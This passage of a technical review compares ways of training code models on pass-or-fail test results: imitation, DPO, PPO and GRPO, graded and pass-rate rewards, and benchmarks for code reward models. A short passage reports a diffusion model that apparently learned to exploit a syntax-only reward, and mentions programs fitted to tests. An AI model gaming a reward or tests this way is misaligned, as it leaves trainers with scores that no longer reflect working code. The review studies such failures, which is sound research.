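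The guarantee holds only if the source is one of the policies in Π and Π is fairly small. This assumes that programmers' habits follow a simple pattern, which is a stronger assumption than that correctness follows a simple rule. Joshi and colleagues show that imitation can fail when only the rule is simple. In their smallest case, the possible answers are 0 and 1. One candidate rule accepts only 0, and another accepts both. If every training example shows 0, both rules fit, so a policy can match the examples perfectly and still answer 1 to new questions, which is wrong if the first rule is the true one.

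Something similar could happen with code. Suppose all the passing programs in a training set start their search from the first item of the list rather than from 0. These programs are consistent with both a rule that forbids starting from 0 and a rule that allows either start. Program B, which starts from 0 and fails, would eliminate the second rule.

This is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to show a model some failures. Joshi and colleagues give a different training method that learns from correct examples alone, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. In practice, an ordinary imitation model might also keep starting from the first item when given new problems.

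### The third answer in direct preference optimisation

DPO trains on failures directly. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) give a theorem showing that driving the DPO loss to zero sends the probability of the rejected answer to 0 but need not raise the probability of the chosen answer. Driving the imitation loss to zero sends the probability of the chosen answer to 1, so the probability of the rejected answer goes to 0 as well.

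The reason is visible in the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)\,\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)\,\pi(y^+)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π gives the current policy's probabilities, π_ref gives the starting policy's, and β is a positive constant. No other answer appears in the formula. Once π(y⁻) reaches zero, the loss is zero for any positive π(y⁺), however small. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers:

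| Policy | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Third, unlabelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The policy with zero imitation loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the chosen answer's probability has dropped by a third even though the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to zero. The policy in the last row also has zero DPO loss, so the theorem describes an outcome that DPO allows but doesn't have to produce.

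The third answer determines whether this outcome does harm. When program A is chosen and B is rejected, the policy's pass rate falls from 30% to 20% if the third answer is D, which crashes. If the third answer is C, which works, the pass rate rises from 80% to 100%, the same as with imitation. If C, the slow sort, is instead the chosen program and A is the third answer, both methods reach a pass rate of 100%. However, the DPO policy writes A, the faster program, 80% of the time, while the imitation policy always writes C.

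DPO can at best equal imitation on correctness in this example, but it can do better on speed. Based on this difference, Yin and colleagues expect imitation to be enough for goals with a checkable best answer, such as correctness, and DPO to add little or do harm. For goals such as efficiency, where a better program may always exist, they expect imitation followed by DPO to work best. They then tested both hypotheses in training experiments.

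The weakness of the second hypothesis is that nothing in the loss directs probability towards a better program. Earlier work cited in the paper found that probability tends to move to the answer that was already most probable. If so, DPO would be safer when the policy's most probable program is usually correct than when it is usually wrong.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches a global minimum, which real training only approaches, and the example has just one pair. More pairs make the gap smaller. With all four usable pairs from the running example, zero loss requires the probabilities of B and D to be zero. If A, B, C and D were the only possible programs, the policy would always write A or C. Real problems have many other possible programs, so labelling more failures reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The imitation half of the theorem assumes a single chosen answer per problem.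 If training copies A and C equally often, the best policy gives each a probability of one half and the loss stays at 0.69. This does no harm because both programs pass.

The same effect occurs in real models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement", which they consider benign or catastrophic depending on which answers become more likely. They trained the model Llama-3-8B with DPO on single questions with one-token answers. When "Yes" was the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When "Sure" was chosen and "Yes" rejected, the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and the answers that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

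The analysis links the effect to pairs whose members have similar internal representations in the model. Pairs of programs may be prone to this because their text can be nearly identical. B, for example, differs from a correct loop only in its starting value. However, similar text doesn't guarantee similar internal representations.

A separate reward model offers only partial protection. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had earlier published a similar example in which the third answer started with a probability of zero. DPO could raise it to 0.9. Reinforcement learning with a reward model could not, because with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best policy is proportional to

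$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer, and zero times anything is zero. But in the later example the third answer starts at 0.5. If the reward model scores it about 0.88β above the chosen answer and gives the rejected answer a very low score, reinforcement learning arrives at the same 0.2, 0 and 0.8. Running the tests on the policy's new programs is a better safeguard, because the third answer then gets a mark of its own.

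### The gap between checking and writing

The main opposing argument is that checking an answer may be easier to learn than writing one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain why training a reward model on preference pairs and then using it for reinforcement learning often works better than training the policy directly on the same pairs, even though the reward model can't add information to them. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring functions and each stage of training finds the exact optimum.

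In practice the two routes gave different results on a summarisation task, even with the same data, starting model and optimiser. The direct route used DPO on human preference pairs. For the other route, the researchers trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 new summaries per post, paired the summaries it scored highest and lowest, and ran DPO on these new pairs. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the second route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

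Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The reward model finds a fairly simple rule for good summaries, so the second stage has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training has to search all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, so the benefit did not come just from more samples.

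They note that the same reasoning would apply to a reward model trained on 0/1 labels. The argument depends on checking being simpler than writing, not on the number of levels in the labels, so the advantage should disappear when checking is no simpler.

They tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which left little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one point. Second, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how closely a summary's words match a human reference in order. A model that predicts this score well must in effect contain the reference, so it could write the reference out directly. With these labels, the reward model brought no improvement. The theory also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, because the examples would then determine the best policy directly, but the gap stayed roughly constant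 as the researchers varied the amount of data.

Other work confirms that checking a solution is not always easier than writing one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers the case where a verifier accepts exactly one next step at each point. If there are few possible steps, an efficient verifier can also be used to write solutions efficiently, by trying the possible steps at each point until it accepts one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites reports of tasks where models showed no advantage in checking, or were better at writing.

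Running a test on code is easy, but a reward model usually has to score a program from its text. Rejecting B requires recognising that every number in the list might be negative, which is most of what a programmer needs to know to avoid the mistake. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification on all inputs. Some faults are easier to spot, such as D's call to a function that doesn't exist. A reward model for code may therefore have a large advantage on some faults and almost none on others.

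Some evidence for a gap is also weaker than it seems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a gap as positive whenever selecting one of several answers is more accurate than generating a single answer. A majority vote can meet this definition without any training on failures.

### A proof that depends on graded rewards

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves an advantage for learning from marks without assuming that checking is easier than solving. It compares a method that gets marks for n of the model's own attempts with methods that copy n correct solutions from an expert. For solutions of up to H tokens, the shortfall of any copying method can be on the order of H/√n, while that of the method using marks is at most on the order of H/n.

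The proof assumes that solutions vary widely in how many tokens they take to reach the answer, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average.

This proof gives a solution one point for every token from the one where it reaches the answer to the end of the budget, rather than a simple pass or fail. With a budget of 100 tokens, an answer at token 20 earns 81 points and an answer at token 90 earns 11. Correct solutions therefore differ in value, and imitation has to copy slow ones along with fast ones, as on a ranked task. If solutions were only marked pass or fail, every solution from an expert who always succeeds would have the same value. The variation in the lower bound would then be zero, and the proof would no longer guarantee any disadvantage for imitation.

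### Predictions for code

| Argument | Prediction for pass-or-fail code | When the prediction is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Informative pairs | Preference learning gains less than it would from a ranking, especially when nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail | The ranking is mostly noise |
| Correct examples | Imitation improves quickly as passing programs accumulate | Correct programs follow no simple pattern |
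| The third answer | DPO at best equals imitation on correctness, but may improve speed or brevity | The data label many failures for each problem |
| Easier checking | A reward model followed by reinforcement learning beats direct training | Programs are short, data are plentiful, or faults are hard to spot by reading |
| Graded rewards | Learning from marks beats copying when the marks also reward short solutions | The mark is only pass or fail |

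These predictions partly agree, since the arguments about the third answer and about easier checking both give reasons to doubt DPO on a fixed set of pairs. They conflict over whether a reward model can improve on imitation when the labels are pass or fail.

The 2021 code result doesn't settle this, because it covers only ranking and had a strong imitation baseline. The results for mathematics verifiers from the same year count against the simplest version of the checking argument. If checking takes fewer examples to learn than writing, verifiers should have had their clearest advantage on small training sets, but they had no advantage there.

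## Training experiments that use pass-or-fail results as labels or rewards

Yin and colleagues tested their two predictions about imitation and DPO on six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They predicted that imitation would be enough for correctness, and this held for all six models. Other studies, some earlier and some later, found conditions under which DPO or reinforcement learning does better than imitation. Which method does better seems to depend a lot on who wrote the programs used for training.

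### Imitation and DPO on the same pairs

The problems came from APPS. Yin and colleagues set aside 500 for testing. For the other 4,500 they collected the human solutions in the dataset and had three larger models write ten more each. A program scored higher the more tests it passed, and a test counted for more if few programs passed it. The highest- and lowest-scoring programs that compiled formed a pair, which gave 3,868 pairs. (If every candidate for a problem passed every test, both programs in its pair would be correct.)

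Yin and colleagues trained three versions of each model, one by imitation of the better programs, one by DPO on the pairs, and one by imitation followed by DPO. The table gives Pass@5 on the test problems:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
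| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

DPO alone did worse than imitation with every model, and adding DPO after imitation never helped. Some of the gaps are small: with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, imitation alone solved six more problems out of 500 than imitation followed by DPO. The agreement across all six models is better evidence than any single gap, although they shared the same pairs and test problems.

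Yin and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of programs during training, using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Imitation made the chosen programs more probable. DPO made every kind of program they tracked less probable, including the chosen ones, even after a round of imitation. Their theorem allows this outcome. DPO also took longer than imitation, with 219 minutes of training on the correctness pairs compared with 122. Running both in turn took 344 minutes.

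The paper also treats security as a task with a checkable best answer. Imitation raised the share of safe programs from 70–77% to 84–90%, while DPO alone reached only 72–81%. Adding DPO after imitation slightly helped three of the six models and slightly hurt the other three.

### Speed, simplicity and length

Yin and colleagues expected imitation followed by DPO to perform best for goals without a known best answer. They took correct programs from the same collection and paired the fastest with the slowest, the simplest with the most complex, and the shortest with the longest. They measured speed by the number of processor instructions, complexity by the number of independent paths through the program, and length by the number of tokens.

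This comes close to the cleaner test that the 2021 experiment lacked, because the problems and the sources of the programs stay the same while the labels change from correctness to a finer quality. A program counted as a success if it passed all tests and beat the APPS reference solution on that quality. The researchers reported the share of problems with at least one success in five attempts (Efficient@5, Simple@5 and Concise@5) and the share of passing programs that beat the reference.

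| Quality | Models for which adding DPO raised the share of problems solved well | Models for which it raised the share of passing programs that beat the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Complexity | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Conciseness | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The first column provides little support for the hypothesis. The four gains in Efficient@5 were 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500. Magicoder fell from 21.0% with imitation alone to 18.4% with both methods, a loss of 13 problems. On complexity, imitation alone was better for five of the six models.

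The second column is more favourable because adding DPO tended to make the passing programs better but could also make fewer programs pass. It is as if, on the largest-number task, the policy moved from C, the slow sort, towards A, the built-in function, but sometimes wrote a broken program. Passing programs from different models may solve different problems, so Yin and colleagues also compared the versions of each model on problems that all of those versions had solved. On these problems, imitation followed by DPO most often gave the best program.

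Imitation also learned these finer qualities better than the theory suggests. After imitation training, 96.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's passing programs were simpler than the reference, up from 30.0%, which left almost no room for DPO to improve. DPO alone reached 63.2%. Each example used for imitation was the simplest of several dozen programs, so the model was already copying something close to the best available. Preference learning did not show the large advantage it had on ranked data in 2021.

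### Reinforcement learning on new programs

A year earlier, Xu and colleagues had compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In each round of PPO, the policy writes new answers and receives a reward for each. A second model estimates the expected reward, and training makes answers more probable if they received more than the estimate and less probable if they received less. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. For code, Xu and colleagues gave 10 points to a program that passed all its tests and 0 to any other, so they needed no reward model.

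APPS supplies no preference pairs, so for DPO they had the model write five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. They called this iterative DPO. The cells give Pass@5 on introductory, interview and competition problems for three sizes of the model Code Llama:

| Size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% |
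| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

PPO made no improvement on imitation at the smallest size and a large one at the biggest. Iterative DPO was below imitation everywhere.

The results were most extreme on CodeContests, a harder collection of contest problems. Each version of the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted ten of them to the hidden tests. The model trained by imitation solved 15.2% of the test problems, and the model trained with PPO solved 22.4%. The model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none, and after one pass through the data it was writing many meaningless fragments of code. The model trained with iterative DPO solved 3.2%.

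A score of zero is better evidence of how a training run can fail than of how well DPO usually works, and Yin and colleagues later found no similar result. PPO can also fail badly. With a batch size of 64 and no special adjustments, it lowered the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% only after they rescaled the rewards, enlarged the batch and slowly updated the reference policy toward the trained one.

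Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods without using test results in training. They trained the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model on five sets of general preferences, such as website votes and ratings by people or models. DPO used the preference pairs directly. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to score new answers. They measured coding with extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The model scored 45.1 before this training. Averaged over the five sets, it scored 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. Most of that 2.9-point gap came from two sets on which DPO damaged coding ability. On the other three, the gap was between 0.5 and 1.8 points.

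### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

When DPO trains on fixed pairs, its loss does not reflect new faults that the policy develops during training. PPO runs the tests on the programs the policy currently writes, so a new fault lowers the reward as soon as it becomes common.

Fixed pairs have a further weakness when the policy did not write them. Making a wrong program less probable helps little if the policy would rarely have written it, and the pairs may not include the policy's own typical mistakes. Xu and colleagues saw this in a dialogue task about safety. DPO on other models' answers gave 55.4% safe replies. DPO reached 71.8% when they first trained the model to imitate safe answers from the same data, so that its own answers became more like those in the pairs. It reached 99.9% after several rounds in which the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them.

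But on code, iterative DPO still did worse than imitation, even with new programs and nearly perfect labels. One possible reason is how Xu and colleagues built the pairs. For many problems none of the five samples passed, so they used a correct solution from the dataset as the better program. When a pair contains one program from the dataset and one from the model, the policy can reduce the loss partly by changing its style. Askell and colleagues had kept human programs out of their pairs to avoid this shortcut.

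In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with imitation, training both only on the model's own programs. They took 384 training problems from MBPP and had each of four models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, write 100 programs per problem. They kept only problems where at least two programs passed and at least one failed, which left between 183 and 261 problems depending on the model. Averaged over the four models, DPO on passing and failing programs gave a higher pass@k than imitation for every k they tried, on both MBPP and HumanEval. Imitation improved pass@1 slightly, but at larger k it left pass@k unchanged or slightly lower.

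This reverses the finding of Yin and colleagues, probably in large part because the programs came from different sources. Yin and colleagues took their imitation examples from people and from models of 32 to 34 billion parameters, so a small model had something new to copy. In the experiment by Gee and colleagues, imitation only showed the model programs that it could already write, and the new information was in the failures. Imitation of the model's own programs also generally made its code slower, whereas DPO on pairs of quick and slow programs cut running times by up to 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval.

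Gee and colleagues also drew a new pair for each problem at the start of each of 30 passes through the data. Their smallest model had a higher pass rate with new pairs than with one fixed pair per problem, and the gain was somewhat larger for DPO than for imitation. This fits the formal argument that DPO is safer when the data include many labeled failures for each problem.

### Putting the weight on the mistake

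*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on their own programs, and looked at where the failing programs differ from the passing ones. Each model wrote ten programs and a set of tests for every problem. A ranking similar to Yin and colleagues' picked the most trustworthy program, and the tests it passed became the standard for the others. No one checked these tests against an outside answer, so the labels contain any mistakes the model made consistently.

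They then split each pair into a shared beginning, a middle that differs, and a shared ending. For B and a correct loop, the middle is the starting value. They gave one model the beginning of a program with either the correct or the incorrect middle, and let it write the rest. The finished program passed 90% of the time after the correct middle and 3% after the incorrect one.

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a long shared ending can have more influence on the loss than the mistake itself. Focused-DPO doubles the weight of the middle and ignores the ending of the rejected program. The figures below are the average share of LiveCodeBench problems solved by five models of about 7 billion parameters:

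| Untrained | SFT | Ordinary DPO | Focused-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 23.6% |

Imitation and ordinary DPO performed about equally well, as imitation and preference learning did on code in 2021. Focused-DPO beat both with each of the five models, so the failing programs did contain information that the passing ones lacked, but ordinary DPO made poor use of it. The gain is modest and depends on the weight given to the middle. On an extended version of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B solved 84.1% of the problems before training, 87.8% after training with the middle counted double, and 76.8% with it counted five times.

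### Imitation in competition coding

A recent system for programming contests shows how much imitation can achieve when there is a strong model to imitate. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started from Nemotron-3-Nano, a model with 30 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active at a time. They fine-tuned it on 1.2 million worked solutions, including the reasoning, from the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for any other. The table shows single-attempt scores on two 2025 contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the ICPC World Finals for university teams, and on a benchmark of contest problems:

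| Stage | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After SFT | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Imitation produced 25 of the 27 points gained on the Olympiad problems. Without imitation, 30 steps of reinforcement learning on the original model raised the Olympiad score only to 24.9%.

To explain the small second gain, Ficek and colleagues point to the strong starting point and to the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO the policy writes a group of programs for the same problem, 16 in this case. Each program's reward is compared with the rest of the group by

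$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the program's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a program more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 2 of the 16 pass, each passing program gets about +2.6 and each failing one about −0.4. If all 16 fail, or all 16 pass, every A_i is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, just as such a group would yield no preference pairs. In addition, a single mark at the end has to cover a solution of up to 255,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, and gives no hint of which step went wrong.

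These results don't show that imitation is a better way to learn from tests than reinforcement learning. The imitation stage made three passes through 1.2 million solutions and had a teacher that scored 55.3% on the same Olympiad. The reinforcement learning stage had only the test results for about 40,000 programs written over 39 steps. After both stages, the model still scored below the teacher on the Olympiad. A laboratory that already has the strongest available model has no such teacher to imitate.

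### Partial credit for failing programs

When every program in a group fails, one remedy is to reward some failures more than others. Le and colleagues did this in 2022 with their four reward levels, and *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the same values a year later.

Le and colleagues found that training on the raw rewards was unstable, so they subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the policy writes by always taking the most probable token. Suppose the policy samples B, which fails a test and earns −0.3. If the baseline is D, which crashes and earns −0.6, B's adjusted reward is +0.3 and B becomes more probable. If the baseline is A, which passes and earns +1, B's adjusted reward is −1.3. The same wrong program can therefore be rewarded early in training and penalised later, once the baseline has improved. Of the variants they tried, leaving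 out the baseline reduced performance the most, because the policy was then penalised for every wrong program, even one much better than its usual output.

They also trained a critic to predict which of the four results a program would get, and used its predictions to give different tokens different shares of the reward. Their complete 770-million-parameter system solved 2.69% of APPS problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.82% for a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model. The system was trained by imitation first, and imitation stayed in the loss with equal weight during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

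### The share of tests passed

A finer-grained reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this with the pass-or-fail reward and kept everything else the same. They trained on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem, and tested on 403 newer or held-out problems. One comparison replaced GRPO with RLOO, a similar method that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

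| Model and method | Pass@1, pass or fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass or fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The finer reward brought no reliable gain with one attempt and was about two points worse with sixteen in every row. In the first row it sped up early training, but the lead disappeared. The two policies in that row ended up solving nearly the same training problems, agreeing on 97% of them. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with the finer reward and switching to pass or fail after a third of training.

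The finer reward gave the policy more information to learn from. Among groups of programs that did not all get the same reward, 77.5% had at least three different reward values. Li and colleagues concluded that the problem was the direction in which this extra information pushed the policy.

To check this, they took 392 problems for which the policy had written no fully correct program and used a stronger model to find a correct one for each. They then made one small update using the policy's own programs and the finer reward, and measured whether the correct program became more probable. Overall, its probability barely changed. When they repeated this with one program at a time, some updates made the correct program more probable and others made it less probable, and these effects largely cancelled out within a group.

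The largest-number task shows how this can happen. Suppose one program returns the last item of the list, so it gets [1, 2, 3] right by luck and scores 0.5. Another calls the built-in function but misspells the name of the list, so it crashes on both tests and scores 0, though it is one letter away from a correct answer. In a group of just these two, GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1 and the second −1. With a pass-or-fail reward, both would fail and get an advantage of zero, so the policy would not change.

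Li and colleagues describe a real case in which the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divided one enormous product by each number passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took a more useful approach but had a logical error and passed none.

A language model then compared the failing programs on the 392 problems with the correct one. It labelled some as close enough to the correct program to fix with a small change, and others as unpromising because they used a different algorithm, were too slow or were fitted to the tests. Both kinds were present for 318 problems, and in 36.5% of these the best unpromising program passed more tests than the best fixable one. For 57.4% of all 392 problems, the finer reward made at least one unpromising program more probable and at least one fixable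 program less probable. These percentages depend on the language model's judgement, and a program that uses a different algorithm is not always unpromising. The measured updates support the same explanation without relying on that judgement.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, agree that the plain share of tests can do worse than pass or fail, but they found a version that does better. They blame the number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one training set, more than nine tests in ten were ones that the policy's programs passed over 80% of the time. A program can then raise its reward most easily by picking up a few more easy tests. Their method gives test j the weight

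$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{N_j + \delta}$$

where ρ_j is the share of the policy's programs that pass the test, N_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, α is a constant that sets how much difficulty matters, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Take ten tests, nine with a pass rate of 0.9 and one with a pass rate of 0.1. With α = 1, each easy test gets about 0.045 and the hard one about 0.90, or twenty times as much. The plain share of tests would count all ten equally.

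Wang and colleagues added this reward to a pass-or-fail reward and improved pass@1 by up to 8.83 points over other methods. Li and colleagues had also tried weights for difficulty, without success, but they fixed the weights in advance and replaced the pass-or-fail reward with the weighted one. Wang and colleagues' weights change as the policy improves and correct for the number of similar tests. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

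### Rewards that don't run the tests

A reward can also give a program partial credit for properties that a computer can check without running it. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution wherever tests exist, and using other signals only to guide the policy towards passing them. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards separately on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models write from left to right, and the other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes. The table gives HumanEval scores for three of the rewards. Static checking looks for faults in the code without running it.

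| Model | Untrained | Syntax only | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.665 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

After training with the syntax reward, DiffuCoder solved about 26 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems and scored lower on all four other benchmarks. A function that does nothing would earn this reward in full, so the reward doesn't favor code that solves the problem. Ouyang and colleagues suspect DiffuCoder learned to exploit the reward in this way. The models that write from left to right changed by only a problem or two on HumanEval, so a reward that is too easy to earn doesn't always hurt performance.

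More surprisingly, execution also made DiffuCoder worse on HumanEval, and static checking beat execution for three of the four models. The researchers trained on the hard part of their dataset, where few programs pass, so execution often gives every program in a group a reward of zero. Static checking still gives those programs different rewards, and it cut training time by up to half for some models. Execution might well have done better than static checking on easier problems. Several of the gaps are also tiny. For example, Seed-Coder's lead with static checking is a single problem.

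Training DiffuCoder on the sum of an execution reward and a formatting reward lowered its HumanEval score to 0.476. It did much better when the rewards were applied one after another, from format to syntax to static checking to execution, and the model moved on only once its average reward at a stage had passed 0.8. Its HumanEval score was then 0.646, just below its score before training, and its scores on three of the other four benchmarks were higher than before training.

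## Benchmarks that test whether reward models prefer working code

Most code has no tests to supply a reward, but a reward model can still score it, because it only has to read the program. To find out how well such scores can replace tests, researchers try reward models on programs whose test results they already know. A model's accuracy depends heavily on which programs they choose. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an open reward model, preferred the working program in 95% of the pairs in one collection and 44% in another.

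### From test results to an answer key

Researchers collect several programs for each problem, run the problem's tests on them, and pair a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one. The reward model scores each program without access to the test results, and a pair counts as correct if the passing program gets the higher score. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

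Any error in the tests becomes an error in the answer key. Suppose the tests for the largest-number task include a very long list but no list of only negative numbers. B, which starts from 0, then passes, and C, the slow sort, runs out of time. The benchmark counts a reward model as wrong for preferring C, even though C's answers are always right.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. Its code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has a correct solution to each HumanEval problem and a copy with a bug inserted by hand. There are 164 pairs in each of six languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust), so the 984 pairs cover only 164 different problems.

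Planted bugs may not look like the mistakes that models make by themselves. Frick, Li and colleagues raised this objection in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from natural mistakes. They had four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, each write 32 programs per prompt, and marked every program with the tests of MBPP-Plus, a version of the MBPP exercises with many more tests. Both programs in a pair always came from the same model, so, as in the work of Askell and colleagues, reward models could not succeed by recognising who wrote each program.

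Frick and colleagues dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its programs passed, which left prompts with 4 to 28 passes out of 32. This removes very easy problems and ones where the few passes might be luck. PPE therefore measures performance on problems of medium difficulty for the model that wrote the programs. It excludes the hardest problems, where a good choice among many attempts would be most valuable.

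The two kinds of pair test different abilities. A correct loop and a copy that starts from 0 have almost the same length, variable names and comments. Style therefore affects both scores equally, and even a small penalty for the bug decides the pair. Two separate attempts, such as A and B, differ in many ways, and the penalty for the bug has to outweigh the other differences. Natural pairs are closer to what happens in training and in best-of-k selection, where the reward model has to score whatever the policy writes.

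### Pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve

If c of n programs for a problem pass, pairwise accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{c\,(n-c)} \sum_{i \text{ passes}} \; \sum_{j \text{ fails}} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i > r_j\,]$$

where r is a program's score and the bracket counts 1 if the passing program scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. A tie counts as one half. In the earlier example, where A scored 2, B 1, C 0.5 and D −1, the accuracy was 3/4.

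With pass-or-fail labels, a standard measure for classifiers gives the same number. Choose a threshold and predict that every program scoring above it will pass. Lowering the threshold past one program at a time gives these results:

| Programs above the threshold | Share of passing programs found | Share of failing programs let through |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
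| A, B, C | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the second column against the third. The area under it consists of one rectangle for each failing program. B's rectangle is 1/2 wide and 1/2 high, because one of the two passing programs scores above B. D's is 1/2 wide and 1 high, because both passing programs score above D. The total area is 1/4 + 1/2, or 3/4 again. In general, each failing program adds a rectangle of width 1/(n − c), whose height is the share of passing programs that score above that failing program. The area is the average of these heights, which is the pairwise accuracy.

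Pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve can differ when researchers pool programs from different problems. The pairwise training loss doesn't set a fixed zero for scores, so a score of 3 may be poor on one problem and excellent on another. Before pooling, Frick and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. This removes the shifts between problems, but it also gives the top-scoring program on every prompt a 1, even if that program is wrong. Their best reward model on code had an area of 0.71 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.74, with the accuracy estimated from five pairs per prompt.

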